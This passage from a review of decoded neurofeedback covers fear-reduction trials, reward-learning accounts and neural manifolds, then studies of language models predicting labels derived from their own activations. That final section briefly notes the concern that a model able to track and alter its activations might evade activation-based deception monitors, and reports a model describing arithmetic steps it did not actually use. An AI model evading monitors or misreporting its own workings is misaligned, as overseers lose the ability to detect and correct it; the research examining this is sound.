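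Training itself does not seem to have frightened participants. They reported no fear, and their skin conductance did not rise on trials when the target pattern was stronger. Their skin conductance was also lower than at the end of the shock session, but this is weaker evidence because they were no longer attached to the shock electrode and had little reason to be afraid.

Koizumi and colleagues also looked at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that usually becomes more active when people learn that a threat is now safe. In their test, it was less active for the target colour than for the control colour (P = 0.049). During training, people whose patterns in this region carried less information about the target pattern tended to lose more of their fear (ρ = −0.52, P = 0.034). The researchers suggest that feedback training reduces fear by a different route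 from ordinary exposure. With 17 people and P values this close to 0.05, this idea needs further testing.

### Inferring the target from other people's brains

This method would not yet help someone with a snake phobia, because building a snake decoder would require showing the person snakes in the scanner, which the treatment is meant to avoid. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, avoided this problem by inferring the person's snake pattern from other people's brain activity.

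Voxels don't match between brains, so a pattern from one person is meaningless if copied directly into another. Hyperalignment is a technique for translating patterns between people. In a simple example with two voxels per person, a dog produces the pattern (3, 1) in the first person and (1, 3) in the second, while a chair produces (1, 3) in the first and (3, 1) in the second. The second person's voxels match the first person's in reverse order. If a snake produces (4, 2) in the first person, it probably produces (2, 4) in the second, so the second person's response can be predicted without showing them a snake.

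The real procedure does this with about 1,000 voxels, each of which can match a mixture of many voxels in another brain:

1. People view 3,600 pictures of 30 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of object, at about one per second, while the scanner records the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects.
2. Software finds weights that bring everyone's responses into one common space, leaving out all the pictures of the feared animal.
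3. It passes other people's responses to the feared animal through the common space and into the voxels of the person to be trained.
4. It trains a decoder on these translated responses to tell the feared animal from everything else.

Each decoder used data from up to 29 other people. The translated decoders were right 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72 per cent for decoders built from the person's own responses to the feared animal. The translation loses some detail, but it lets the software learn from far more scans.

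Seventeen people with strong fears of at least two animals, but no diagnosed phobia, then trained for five days. A computer randomly picked one of each person's feared animals as the target and another as the control, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Participants had seen pictures of both animals in the first scanning session so the researchers could check the decoders' accuracy.

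Amygdala responses to the target animal fell after training (P = 0.028), but responses to the control animal did not (P = 0.69). The difference between these changes was significant (P = 0.031). Skin conductance also fell for the target animal (P = 0.014) but not for the control (P = 0.99). The paper reports the difference between the animals as F(1, 244) = 2.13 with P = 0.033, but an F of 2.13 would give a P of about 0.15. The 2.13 is probably a t value, which would match the reported P, and in that case the difference is significant. At the end, 47 per cent of participants correctly guessed which animal had been the target, about the rate expected by chance.

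The amygdala response fell with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.62, and skin conductance with one of 0.55. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues point out that these are similar to the values reported for exposure therapy, between 0.42 and 0.68. The comparison may overstate the benefit to patients, because people with a phobia seek help for fear and avoidance, and a smaller amygdala response is useful to them only if these also decrease.

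It is also unclear why the training reduced fear. Participants may have become used to the animal by repeatedly activating its pattern with no bad result, as in exposure therapy, or the money may have given the pattern a pleasant association. Chiba, Kanazawa and colleagues (2019), in *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder*, tried to separate these explanations with a model. Its measure of exposure is the number of trials on which the target pattern was stronger than chance or than the control pattern. Its measure of reward is the sum of the squared amounts by which the target's probability exceeded one half. The amounts are squared because both the pattern and the payment grow with that probability.

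The two sums can rank people differently. Someone with four trials at a probability of 0.6 scores 4 for exposure and 0.04 for reward. Someone with one trial at 0.9 and three at 0.4 scores 1 for exposure and 0.16 for reward. Chiba and colleagues applied the model to the data from the coloured stripes and the feared animals, and concluded that exposure was the main factor. But the scores for the coloured stripes were nearly all-or-nothing, so almost every successful trial had a probability near 1 and added about as much as any other to each sum. This makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

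### What is known about patients

As of 2026, the evidence for clinical benefit comes from very small studies. The most careful is *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024), whose participants had diagnosed phobias of at least two animals. It was the first to use decoders built entirely from other people's scans. In the pictures participants viewed to align their brain activity with those scans, happy human faces replaced the animals they feared.

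The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to one, three or five days of training. They had planned to analyse 30 but lost their funding when the pandemic slowed recruitment. The main analysis covers 18 people, six in each group. Amygdala responses fell for the target animal but not for the control animal, as the researchers had predicted. No one dropped out because of the treatment. The groups were too small to show whether five days worked better than one.

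Two features of the trial make the result less secure. First, the software chose as the target whichever feared animal it could decode best, and picked the control from the rest. The 2018 experiment chose the target at random, so any differences between the two animals other than training arose by chance. In this trial, the target animals may have differed systematically from the controls, for example by having a more distinctive appearance. Cushing and colleagues checked that decoding accuracy did not predict feedback scores, but that does not show that the two kinds of animal were otherwise alike. Second, the main analysis leaves out two people who closed their eyes or turned away from the pictures during the fear test, and who may have been among the most frightened.

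The trial's main outcome was the amygdala response, not whether people felt less afraid. The researchers predicted beforehand that people's own ratings of their fear would stay the same, as they had in people without a diagnosis. They proposed studying the effect on real-life encounters with feared animals in a larger trial.

The researchers think the body's reaction to a threat can change separately from the feeling of fear. If so, the training might make later exposure therapy easier to bear, which is roughly how they propose to use it. Alternatively, a treatment that leaves the feeling unchanged may fail to give patients the help they wanted. Deciding between these possibilities would require testing whether people who have had the training are more willing to begin exposure therapy, or more likely to finish it.

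Chiba and colleagues tested decoded neurofeedback on four people with post-traumatic stress disorder who had been victims of domestic violence or child abuse and who found pictures of angry men very distressing. The feedback targeted the pattern for angry male faces in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain that responds to facial expressions. While collecting data for the decoder, the researchers used visual masking to make the faces less distressing. After three days of feedback, the severity of the patients' symptoms had fallen significantly, by about as much as reported for ordinary neurofeedback.

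With four patients and no comparison group, the improvement could have had many causes, including time and the attention of a research team. In a study of ordinary neurofeedback, *fMRI neurofeedback facilitates anxiety regulation in females with spider phobia*, women learned to lower activity in the insula, a region involved in anxiety, while a control group did not receive this training. Three months later, both groups were much less afraid of spiders and no longer differed, so a researcher without the control group would have credited the training with the whole improvement. The training may still have helped, because among the trained women, those who had lowered their insula activity most also improved most.

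Decoded neurofeedback is still only a proposal for treating obsessive-compulsive disorder. Zhang, Trambaiolli and colleagues (2026), in *Neurofeedback interventions for obsessive-compulsive and related disorders*, describe their discussion of it as conceptual and do not claim that it works. They found nine studies of ordinary neurofeedback for the condition, most of them small. In a double-blind trial, patients who received real feedback improved modestly more than controls but were no better at controlling the brain region they had trained. This suggests that some of the benefit came from something other than control of the region, such as effort or the expectation of getting better.

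There has also been little independent replication. Mitsuo Kawato, an inventor on patents for decoded neurofeedback, co-authored all six decoded neurofeedback papers described in this section. ATR, the institute where much of the work took place, originally owned the patents. The researchers disclose this in several of the papers, and the experimenters did not know the target in the trials with feared animals, which guards against some biases. A larger trial by a separate group, with sham feedback and a measure of whether patients can go near what they fear, would be the most useful next step.

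## How people learn these patterns, and which they fail to learn

Huang asked how anyone in the 2011 experiment could find the right pattern among so many in 180 attempts a day. The same question applies to every decoded neurofeedback study. Participants have hundreds of voxels to adjust, don't know the target, and get one number every 20 seconds. The fullest answer is in the 2019 review by Shibata and colleagues, which treats the training as reinforcement learning. On this account, the brain becomes more likely to repeat whatever activity came just before a reward.

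### Learning from reward alone

The review proposes, partly by elimination, that people learn these patterns from reward. The brain can learn from repeated exposure to a stimulus, but participants don't see the target during induction. It can also learn by comparing its output with a correct example, but the disc's size doesn't show participants a pattern to copy. Learning from reward requires only a score, and participants receive money in proportion to theirs.

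Shibata and colleagues simulated how this could work in the visual cortex. Their network has 714 model neurons, each with a preferred stripe orientation, whose activity feeds 50 simulated voxels. On each trial the network starts from random activity and settles into the pattern for one orientation. A decoder reads the voxels, and every connection between two neurons then changes according to a simple rule:

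new connection = old connection + R × learning rate × activity of neuron 1 × activity of neuron 2

R is 1 if the decoder picks the target orientation and 0 if it picks another. Connections between neurons that were active together therefore strengthen after a successful trial and stay the same after an unsuccessful one. At first the network settled into each orientation about equally often. After 1,800 trials it favoured the target (P = 0.003 across ten versions of the network), although R was its only information about the target.

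The simulation works because the network can settle only into patterns that correspond to some orientation. It only has to search through angles, a far smaller task than searching every possible combination of 50 voxel signals. Shibata and colleagues think real brains have a similar advantage. Nerve cells are so interconnected that their activity varies in a limited number of ways, and the target pattern is probably among those that already occur spontaneously.

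A rough calculation shows how much it would help if voxels varied together. Suppose that 239 voxels, the average number in the 2011 decoder, vary independently and count equally toward the score. Each voxel's activity would then correlate with the score at about 0.065 (one divided by the square root of 239). Chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.075 in a day of 180 trials, so it would be hard to detect which voxels were helping. If the same voxels varied in only ten independent ways, each of those would correlate with the score at about 0.32, which is easy to detect in a day. Learning doesn't require a good estimate for every voxel, since many small changes in roughly the right direction add up, but it should be much faster when there are fewer ways to vary.

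The review also argues that the decoder makes the search easier. The score depends on a weighted sum, so more activity in a voxel with a positive weight always raises the score, and more activity in one with a negative weight always lowers it, regardless of the other voxels. The researchers conclude that the brain can adjust each voxel separately without searching for a whole pattern. This rules out getting stuck on a pattern that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. It doesn't explain how the brain discovers the sign of each weight, which the person never sees.

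The evidence that real activity varies in few ways is weaker than the argument. Shibata and colleagues computed principal components for the voxel patterns in five studies and counted how many they needed to account for 80 per cent of the variation. They reasoned that completely random patterns would require 80 per cent of the components, and every study required significantly fewer. But this is a very weak test, because even pure noise, measured on a limited number of trials, yields some components that look larger than others. They also concede that the blood signal could vary in few ways regardless of what the nerve cells are doing.

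Their simulation predicted that if training makes the target pattern a habit, the pattern should also become more common when people are just looking at the centre of the screen. The researchers found no significant increase in the six people who trained for ten days (P = 0.149), but with so few people they could easily have missed a real one.

Activity in the brain's reward system might be better evidence for reward learning. Across 73 participants in the five studies, activity in the ventral striatum, putamen and medial prefrontal cortex, which all help process rewards, rose with the size of the disc. This fits the theory, but a larger disc meant more money, and these areas would presumably respond to money even in people who had learned nothing.

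Animal experiments come closer to showing that the reward system drives this learning. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which rodents learned to control their own brain signals. Researchers could prevent this learning by using light to silence the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. In freely moving monkeys, stimulating reward centres trained nerve activity without any other feedback.

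Several of the people who wrote the 2019 review also worked on the 2021 paper that released the scans, where they were more cautious. In that paper, Cortese and colleagues call the underlying mechanism "rather elusive" and reinforcement learning "one plausible mechanism", which seems a fair reading of the human evidence.

### Could people be using a mental strategy?

The main rival explanation is that people discover a way of thinking that enlarges the disc and then use it on purpose. Many ordinary neurofeedback studies encourage this, for example by telling participants to imagine moving. According to Sitaram and colleagues, practitioners often report that people make little progress until they have such a strategy.

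Interviews from decoded neurofeedback suggest the opposite, since only two of the 90 participants reported a strategy related to the target. The interviews are good evidence that people did not know what the pattern stood for, but a strategy can work without having anything to do with the target's meaning. Suppose that thinking about food happened to shift someone's visual cortex toward the pattern for 10-degree stripes. That person could deliberately think about food to earn more money without knowing that the target was a set of stripes. Interviewers would then record a strategy unrelated to the target, which is what they usually recorded.

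To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to know whether people's scores rose when they used a particular strategy and fell when they stopped using it. An interview after several days of training is a poor way to find this out.

Sepulveda and colleagues compared feedback with instructions more directly, in an experiment that Sitaram and colleagues summarise. Four groups spent two days trying to raise average activity in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. One group received only feedback, and the others also received money, instructions to imagine movements, or both. The group given feedback and money reached the highest activity, but only the group given feedback alone improved significantly from the first day to the second.

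People can learn without a suggested strategy, and instructions don't always help. But the experiment can't show that instructions slow learning. Sitaram and colleagues point out that a group that learned quickly on the first day would have had less room to improve on the second. The target was also the average signal in one region, which people might raise straight away by imagining movement, whereas nobody knows what to imagine to produce a particular pattern across 200 voxels.

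The timing of the feedback may affect which kind of learning people use. In simulations, a continuously updated score worked better for a learner who tried out strategies, while a single score after each attempt, as in decoded neurofeedback, worked better for automatic learning from reward. Some researchers have proposed that the two kinds of learning could also operate together. Someone might deliberately pay closer attention to the screen while their reward system strengthened patterns they were unaware of.

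### Sham feedback and the placebo dispute

The benefits of neurofeedback might come from something other than learning to control the brain. Thibault and colleagues argued in papers from 2016 and 2017 that placebo effects, or bodily changes such as altered breathing, could explain many results of conventional fMRI neurofeedback. Participants in those studies usually knew what they were training and what it was supposed to do. They may have felt better after hours in an expensive scanner with an attentive research team, even if they hadn't learned to control anything.

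The standard way to test for this is sham feedback. According to Chiba and colleagues, the sham score comes from someone else's brain signal or from an artificial one. They distinguish this from active control feedback, which is based on a different aspect of the person's own brain activity. A waiting list is a much weaker control, because people on it get neither time on the machine nor the attention that comes with it.

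Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder shows why the choice of control condition matters. Zhang and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of nine studies in which symptoms improved by 6.8 points more on a 40-point scale with neurofeedback than in the control conditions, which would be a large benefit. But chance could explain very little of the variation between the studies' results, and in another meta-analysis only one of five trials had used sham feedback. In some studies that trained brainwaves, patients' symptoms improved although the trained signal did not change significantly. Sitaram and colleagues report that people also sometimes learn to control the signal without any change in their symptoms. If controlling the signal were what helped patients, the signal and the symptoms should usually change together.

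In their reply, Shibata and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to decoded neurofeedback because participants aren't told its purpose. People who don't know which orientation, colour or animal the disc represents can't expect to improve on that one in particular, or work out what result the experimenter wants. In the 2018 experiment on feared animals, the experimenters didn't know the target either. Their argument that breathing is unlikely to produce a fine local pattern also applies to this criticism.

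Hiding the target from participants is strong evidence that hope alone did not cause the improvement when the experiment also compares the target with a similar item they did not train. A hope of becoming less afraid should reduce fear of both the trained and the untrained animal. Without that comparison, hiding the target is much weaker evidence. The four patients with post-traumatic stress disorder did not know that the disc tracked the pattern for angry male faces, but they knew the research was about their condition and may well have hoped to improve.

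The review describes the 2018 experiment as a double-blind replication of the earlier one with coloured stripes. This overstates the case, because the two experiments differed in the kind of fear, the way the researchers built the decoders and the length of training. The later experiment's success suggests that the method works in more than one setting.

Kvamme and colleagues objected that training in the 2011 experiment may have changed brain activity and behaviour without one causing the other. Sham feedback and a hidden target do not rule out this possibility.

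### People who do not learn

Many neurofeedback participants never learn to control the signal. Sitaram and colleagues list this among the field's main problems, along with benefits that fade. A review they cite found that attention was related to success and motivation and mood predicted it moderately well. Another study found that the amount of grey matter in the right putamen, one of the regions that responded to the disc, predicted how well people learned.

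In *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback*, ten people tried to hold activity in a chosen brain region at a low, medium or high level, once with feedback and once without. Activity in the striatum was related to whether they succeeded. Together with the finding about the putamen, this suggests that people may differ in how well their brains learn from a reward. But both findings are correlations, and doing well at a task naturally makes the reward system more active.

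Sitaram and colleagues also based a model on a different theory, active inference, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to reduce its prediction errors. They represented learners as a network with an upper level that plans mental actions, and non-learners as a network without that level. The simpler network found a successful mental action only by chance. The model shows that a lack of planning could produce non-learners, but not that real non-learners lack planning. It also doesn't fit well with decoded neurofeedback, where people seem to learn without a useful plan.

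It is hard to tell how many people fail at decoded neurofeedback, because the papers mostly report group averages. The correlation of 0.74 in the 2011 experiment implies that some participants raised the score much less than others. Some studies also select people before training starts. In the confidence experiment, for example, a few of the 17 candidates dropped out because their decoders were too inaccurate. They did not fail to learn, because they never had a useful score to follow. A decoder that barely passes the accuracy test could cause a similar problem during training, and the person would then appear to have failed.

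### Patterns that the brain does not normally produce

A person may also fail because their brain can't produce the target pattern. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested this in two rhesus monkeys with a brain–computer interface, which lets brain activity control a device directly. Electrodes recorded 85 to 91 signals from each monkey's primary motor cortex, the area that sends commands to the muscles. A computer turned these signals into the speed and direction of a cursor, which the monkey steered to targets on a screen.

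Each day began with a mapping that the monkey could use easily. While the monkey used it, the researchers measured which signals tended to rise and fall together, and summarised these joint changes in ten dimensions, which they call the intrinsic manifold. They then changed the mapping and tested whether the monkey could regain control within the session. Some of the new mappings used the existing joint patterns in a new way, while others required signals to combine in ways they normally did not.

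Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with three cells, where cells 1 and 2 always have the same activity and cell 3 varies freely. The possible patterns are (a, a, b). At first the cursor's speed is cell 1 plus cell 2, so the monkey speeds it up by raising a. If the researchers then make the speed depend on cell 3, the monkey has to raise b instead, which it can already do. But if they set the speed to cell 1 minus cell 2, every pattern the monkey normally produces gives a speed of zero. To move the cursor, it would have to make the activity of cells 1 and 2 differ.

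The monkeys usually regained control when the new mapping lay inside the manifold (42 sessions) and mostly failed when it lay outside (54 sessions). The difference was significant in each animal (P < 10⁻⁶ and P < 10⁻³). When the researchers restored the original mapping after a session inside the manifold, the monkeys were briefly worse at it, a sign that they had adapted to the new one. They showed no such decline after sessions outside the manifold.

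Sadtler and colleagues checked whether the second kind of mapping was harder for some other reason. Both kinds disrupted the monkeys' control equally at first, lay equally far from the original mapping, and required similar changes in the activity of individual cells. The monkeys also hardly moved, so hand movements did not explain the result. These checks make the manifold the most likely explanation, at least for learning over a few hours in the motor cortex of two animals.

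Monkeys can also learn to change the firing of single cells in the motor cortex, which is consistent with this result because they can do so without leaving the manifold. Sitaram and colleagues describe early experiments in which a meter showed the animal how close its nerve activity was to earning a reward. In the example above, a monkey rewarded for raising cell 1 would only need to raise a, and cell 2 would rise too. Control of one cell goes beyond the manifold only if the animal has to hold the cell's usual partners still. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that joint patterns of firing may be closer to the basic units of voluntary control than single cells are.

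According to Sitaram and colleagues, animals can learn mappings outside the manifold, but it typically takes several days. At first the cells become less coordinated with one another, as if the animal were trying things at random, and later they become coordinated in a new way.

Shibata and colleagues rely on the monkey result in their account of decoded neurofeedback, and it helps explain why the method works. The decoders learn their targets from activity that a picture or a task has already produced, so the targets are likely to be patterns the brain can easily produce again. For the same reason, the method's successes are weak evidence that it could teach people patterns that are harder to produce. Training people on a target that no stimulus produces would be a better test. *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024) used neurofeedback to teach people new visual categories,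 and afterwards both behaviour and brain activity showed biases for the learned categories but not for control categories. However, people might have learned the categories by regrouping patterns they already had, much as the monkeys did with mappings inside the manifold.

Evidence suggests that the manifold matters for people too, and that it can change. Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) recorded brainwaves across the whole scalp while people learned to operate a brain–computer interface, and found that the manifold changed shape as they learned (*De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*). In *Neural excursions from manifold structure explain patterns of learning*, people adapted their movements to a new task in a scanner on two consecutive days, without neurofeedback. How far their brain activity strayed from the manifold was related to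 how they learned and relearned the task.

*Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback* (Busch, Fincke and colleagues, 2024) is the closest human counterpart to the monkey experiment. Over several fMRI sessions, participants used their brain activity to steer through a virtual environment. Their performance improved significantly more when the feedback came from the main components of their brain activity than when it came from lower-ranked ones. The full study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026. The Swanson School of Engineering, where one of the monkey study's senior researchers works, announced that it had "validated their findings in humans".

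Busch and colleagues compared strong components with weak ones in regions involved in higher cognition, using a slow blood signal, and their results may not show that people are unable to produce the weaker patterns. Noise swamps a weak component more easily, so a score computed from it may respond less reliably to anything the person does. People could then do worse because the feedback is poor, even if they could produce the pattern. The same difficulty arises with language models, which control their activations best along directions where those activations already vary a lot.

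## Language models predicting labels computed from their own activations

In decoded neurofeedback, people try to change a score but do not have to predict it. Kamiya's volunteers in 1962 instead had to say whether they were producing alpha waves. Ji-An and colleagues gave language models both tasks. They first tested whether a model could correctly label a new sentence after seeing other sentences with labels computed from its own activations.

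They released the work in May 2025, revised it in October, and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The first author is Li Ji-An, and some later papers cite the work as Li and colleagues.

Ji-An and colleagues began from evidence that models describe their own working accurately on some tasks and wrongly on others. Earlier researchers had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, did arithmetic internally. When it multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, its explanation matched the steps the researchers found. When it added 36 and 59, it used several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, but its explanation described the standard method. Ji-An and colleagues wanted to choose an internal quantity themselves and test whether a model could report it. They were also concerned about safety, because some proposed monitoring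 systems look for signs of deception or harm in a model's activations, and a model that could track and change those activations might evade them.

### From a sentence to a label

Three formulas turn a sentence into a label. For a sentence of T tokens, let h₁ to h_T be the lists of activations at one chosen layer, w the chosen direction and θ a threshold:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

a = w · h̄

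y = 1 if a is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise

Each label uses the average, projection and median threshold from the earlier worked example. The median splits the sentences evenly, so a model that always answers 1 is right only about half the time. Every label in a prompt comes from the same layer and direction. Using eight levels instead of two gave similar results.

They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 7 billion. All were trained to follow instructions, because such models should do the task better and because people use them as assistants. Most results come from Llama-3.1-8B on ETHICS, a collection of short first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They repeated the experiments on three other datasets.

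| Dataset | Sentences | Model in the comparison of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | First-person accounts of moral or immoral behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B |
| True-False | True and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and science | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Emotion | Scenarios involving happiness or sadness | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Sycophancy | Sentences by Claude Opus 4.1 that are sycophantic or sincere, and that agree or disagree | Llama-3.2-3B |

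They drew 1,200 sentences at random from each dataset, and used 600 to find the directions and the other 600 for the prompts. A probe fits the sentences it learns from better than new ones, so reusing those sentences in the prompts would have given labels that matched human judgements unusually well.

### Why these directions

The researchers suspected that a model might more easily report its activations along a direction if the direction has a meaning or if the activations vary a lot along it. They tested the first idea with the probe direction and the second with principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. They call the first four components "early" and the last three "late" in their summaries.

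Late components are an extreme test. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activation values per token, but 600 sentences can define at most 599 components, so component 512 is near the end. The activations hardly vary along it, and another 600 sentences would probably have given a different direction in that position. Its labels therefore split the sentences in half almost arbitrarily.

### What the model sees

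The prompt opens by instructing the model to give a score of 0 or 1 after each sentence and to work out how the score is calculated. The instruction, which Ji-An and colleagues printed in full in their first version, describes this as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence" and does not mention morality. In every round the user's message is just "Say something", because a request for something immoral, for example, could reveal the direction. The model's turn then contains a prefilled sentence followed by that sentence's score.

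With invented labels, a very short prompt might contain these sentences:

| Sentence in the model's turn | Score |
|---|---|
| I told my baby I loved her when she cried. | 1 |
| I told my baby I hated her when she cried. | 0 |
| I left work early to visit my mother. | 0 |
| I returned the wallet I found to its owner. | to be predicted |

Most people would call the third sentence acceptable, but its label here is 0 because its projection falls below the median. Such mismatches would also occur in real prompts, and a model that labeled sentences by moral judgment alone would mislabel those sentences.

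The researchers can get the model's prediction without having it write an answer. They compare the scores it assigns to the tokens "1" and "0" just before the digit and choose the token with the higher score. They can do this for every sentence in one long prompt, so the fiftieth prediction follows 49 labelled examples.

They measured accuracy and cross-entropy, which takes the model's certainty into account. If the model gives the correct digit a probability p, its cross-entropy on that sentence is −ln p, so lower is better. Correct answers with p = 0.9 and p = 0.6 count the same toward accuracy, but their cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.51.

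### Which labels the models predicted

Ji-An and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them in the text, so their results show how the accuracies rank more clearly than their exact values. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all layers, predictions improved with more examples. Accuracy on labels from the probe direction rose quickly, levelled off, and stayed above accuracy on every principal component. The model also learned labels from the principal components, and did better on early components than on late ones.

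Accuracy on a given component varied from layer to layer in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers found that this variation did not depend on how closely the component lined up with the probe direction. They conclude that something besides meaning and variance must matter. Another possibility is that components with the same number have little in common across layers. The researchers computed the components separately at each layer, so the fourth component at layer 8 and the fourth at layer 24 are different directions. One may follow the topic of the sentence and the other its length.

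To find out how well a model could have done, Ji-An and colleagues compared the models with an ideal observer, a logistic regression trained to predict the labels directly from the activations. The regression did much better than the models. They infer that the information is available inside the model but that the model can report only part of it.

The gap could also arise because the model learns less efficiently. Logistic regression adjusts thousands of weights to fit the labels, while the language model has to find the rule in a single pass through the prompt. The model might fail to find it even if it could detect the activations. The ideal observer's accuracy reflects how much information the activations contain, but comparing the model with it doesn't show whether the gap comes from poor access to that information or from poor learning.

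### The "metacognitive space"

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Ji-An and colleagues say that the directions a model can report approximately span a "metacognitively reportable space", with far fewer dimensions than the full space of activations. They don't estimate how many dimensions this space has, and their only figure, between 32 and 128, comes from control tasks, in which the model tries to change its activations. They compare the space with the intrinsic manifold that Sadtler and colleagues found in monkeys, who could quickly learn to use existing patterns of brain activity but not new ones.

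The comparison is reasonable for control, but prediction can be difficult because the labels in a prompt don't determine the direction. With 256 labelled sentences and 4,096 numbers per list, infinitely many directions would in practice give every label correctly, but they would label some new sentences differently. Any learner has to prefer some of these directions. A learner that favours directions along which the sentences differ most will do well on early components and badly on late ones, whether it works with the model's activations or with some other description of the same sentences. People in decoded neurofeedback face a similar search.

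The pattern in the results therefore fits either a limited capacity for self-monitoring or ordinary learning from few examples. The researchers also tested only eight directions at each layer. To show that the reportable directions form a space, they would need to test mixtures of them, such as a direction halfway between the first and second components.

### Is this monitoring or ordinary in-context learning?

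As in ordinary in-context learning, the model reads sentences with labels and predicts the next label. Ji-An and colleagues give two reasons for calling this monitoring. First, the labels come from the model's own activations, so the experimenter can choose exactly which internal quantity to ask about. In most research on in-context learning, the labels come from people or from some other program. Second, they argue that the model cannot succeed by repeating patterns from its training data, because nobody had written these labels down before, and so must rely on mechanisms that monitor its internal states.

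In the first version of the paper, which claimed less, Ji-An and colleagues explicitly said they were not claiming that the method reveals metacognitive abilities beyond those seen in standard in-context learning. They saw the method's advantage as specifying which internal process the labels refer to.

The argument in the revised version depends on how Ji-An and colleagues define first-order and second-order processes. A process is first-order if the model needs it to perform a task, such as telling moral sentences from immoral ones. A second-order process uses the results of a first-order process and can be useful, but the model could do the basic task without it. To count as metacognitive reporting, a second-order process must hold information about the first-order process and be able to express it in words or digits. Under this definition, a correct label is enough to show that a second-order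 process exists.

This covers a great deal. When a model says that a film review is positive, some internal activity represents the review's tone, and a further step turns it into the word "positive". If the task is to understand the review, that further step is useful but unnecessary, so it qualifies. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use the same example. They point out that classifying the tone of a text is a readout of hidden states, and that nobody takes it as evidence that the model is examining itself. They want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, which a correct answer alone cannot provide. They acknowledge that Ji-An and colleagues did not claim this much, and Ji-An and colleagues say in the original paper that they aren't trying to prove metacognition in the full philosophical sense.

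Even a modest claim that a model monitors its activations requires those activations to matter to its predictions, and computing the labels from them doesn't show that they do. The text determines the activations, which determine the label, so the label is a function of the text. Someone who has never seen the activations might learn that function from the examples, just as a person might learn to predict which jokes will make a friend laugh. The prediction task shows privileged access only if the model does better than an observer who has the same sentences and labels but can't see its internal state.

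One detail of the experiment makes it less likely that the model predicts the labels by accessing its current activations. The researchers computed the labels in a separate stage, before they assembled the prompts. A sentence's activations depend partly on the text before it, so its activations inside a long prompt may differ from those that produced its label. In effect, the model has to predict how it represented the sentence earlier, and it can't check this from its current activations.

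The other detail is that the model cannot directly use the last-layer activations that define some of the labels. A later token can use an earlier token's activations only through attention, which at each layer draws on the output of the layer before. Layer 32 is the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, so its output on the words of a sentence is not available when the model predicts the sentence's label. If the model predicts last-layer labels better than chance, it must be using activations from earlier layers or the words themselves. The researchers' interpretation could still be right, because each layer adds to the activations it receives, and layer 31's output therefore contains much of what layer 32's will.

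### Scrambled labels, and a classifier that sees only the words

Singh and colleagues tested whether the models needed their activations to make these predictions. They first repeated the probe experiment on ETHICS, but randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels among the sentences before training the probe. The probe therefore learned a direction unrelated to morality, but the new labels still came from the model's activations.

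After the shuffle, accuracy fell from well above chance to close to the majority-class baseline, the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common label. This was true of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen 2.5 model. The shuffle should have made little difference if the models could monitor their activations along any direction. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original success is consistent with the models picking up the moral meaning of the sentences, which would not require access to their activations.

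This result alone does not contradict Ji-An and colleagues, who already said that models can report only some directions. They found that directions with little meaning and little variance are hard to report, and a probe trained on random labels probably gives such a direction. The scrambled labels may also be hard for any learner. If a classifier with full access to the activations could not learn them from the same number of examples, the model's failure would be little evidence about whether it can access its own activations. The experiment does show that success on the probe direction depends on meaning, which anyone can get by reading the text.

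The other experiment is more damaging because it concerns the principal components, which were the best evidence against the explanation from meaning, since most have no obvious interpretation. But a component can correlate with a property of the text that nobody has named, or with a superficial one such as sentence length. If long sentences tend to be labeled 1, a model can learn this from the examples without monitoring its activations.

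To test this, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at layer 0, the lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. At layer 0, the word "bank" has the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. They averaged the lists over each sentence, which also discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. The classifier had to predict labels based on a principal component of a deeper layer's activations, which the model computes only after processing the whole sentence. The researchers repeated this for each layer and averaged the results.

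The classifier, which uses only rough information about which words a sentence contains, matched or beat the language model's own predictions when both had the same number of examples. Singh and colleagues report this for the first component and say the results were similar for the other components and for Llama-3.1-70B.

The ideal observer, a classifier given the full activations, predicts the labels much better than the language model does. A classifier given only the words does about as well as the model or slightly better. The difference between the two classifiers is the extra information that processing the sentence adds, and access to its activations should have let the model use that information. The results come from separate papers, so they may not be exactly comparable, but both papers used the same dataset and the same 8-billion-parameter model.

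Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the same cues as the classifier. Suppose each labels 75 of 100 sentences correctly. If the model relies on the same words as the classifier, it should also mislabel most of the 25 sentences the classifier gets wrong. If it labels 15 of those 25 correctly, it must be using something else. That could still be grammar or context, which another reader could also use, so the next step would be to compare the model with a different language model given the same sentences and labels. Singh and colleagues say their results show that the original findings do not require privileged access, but that another version of the experiment might still demonstrate it.

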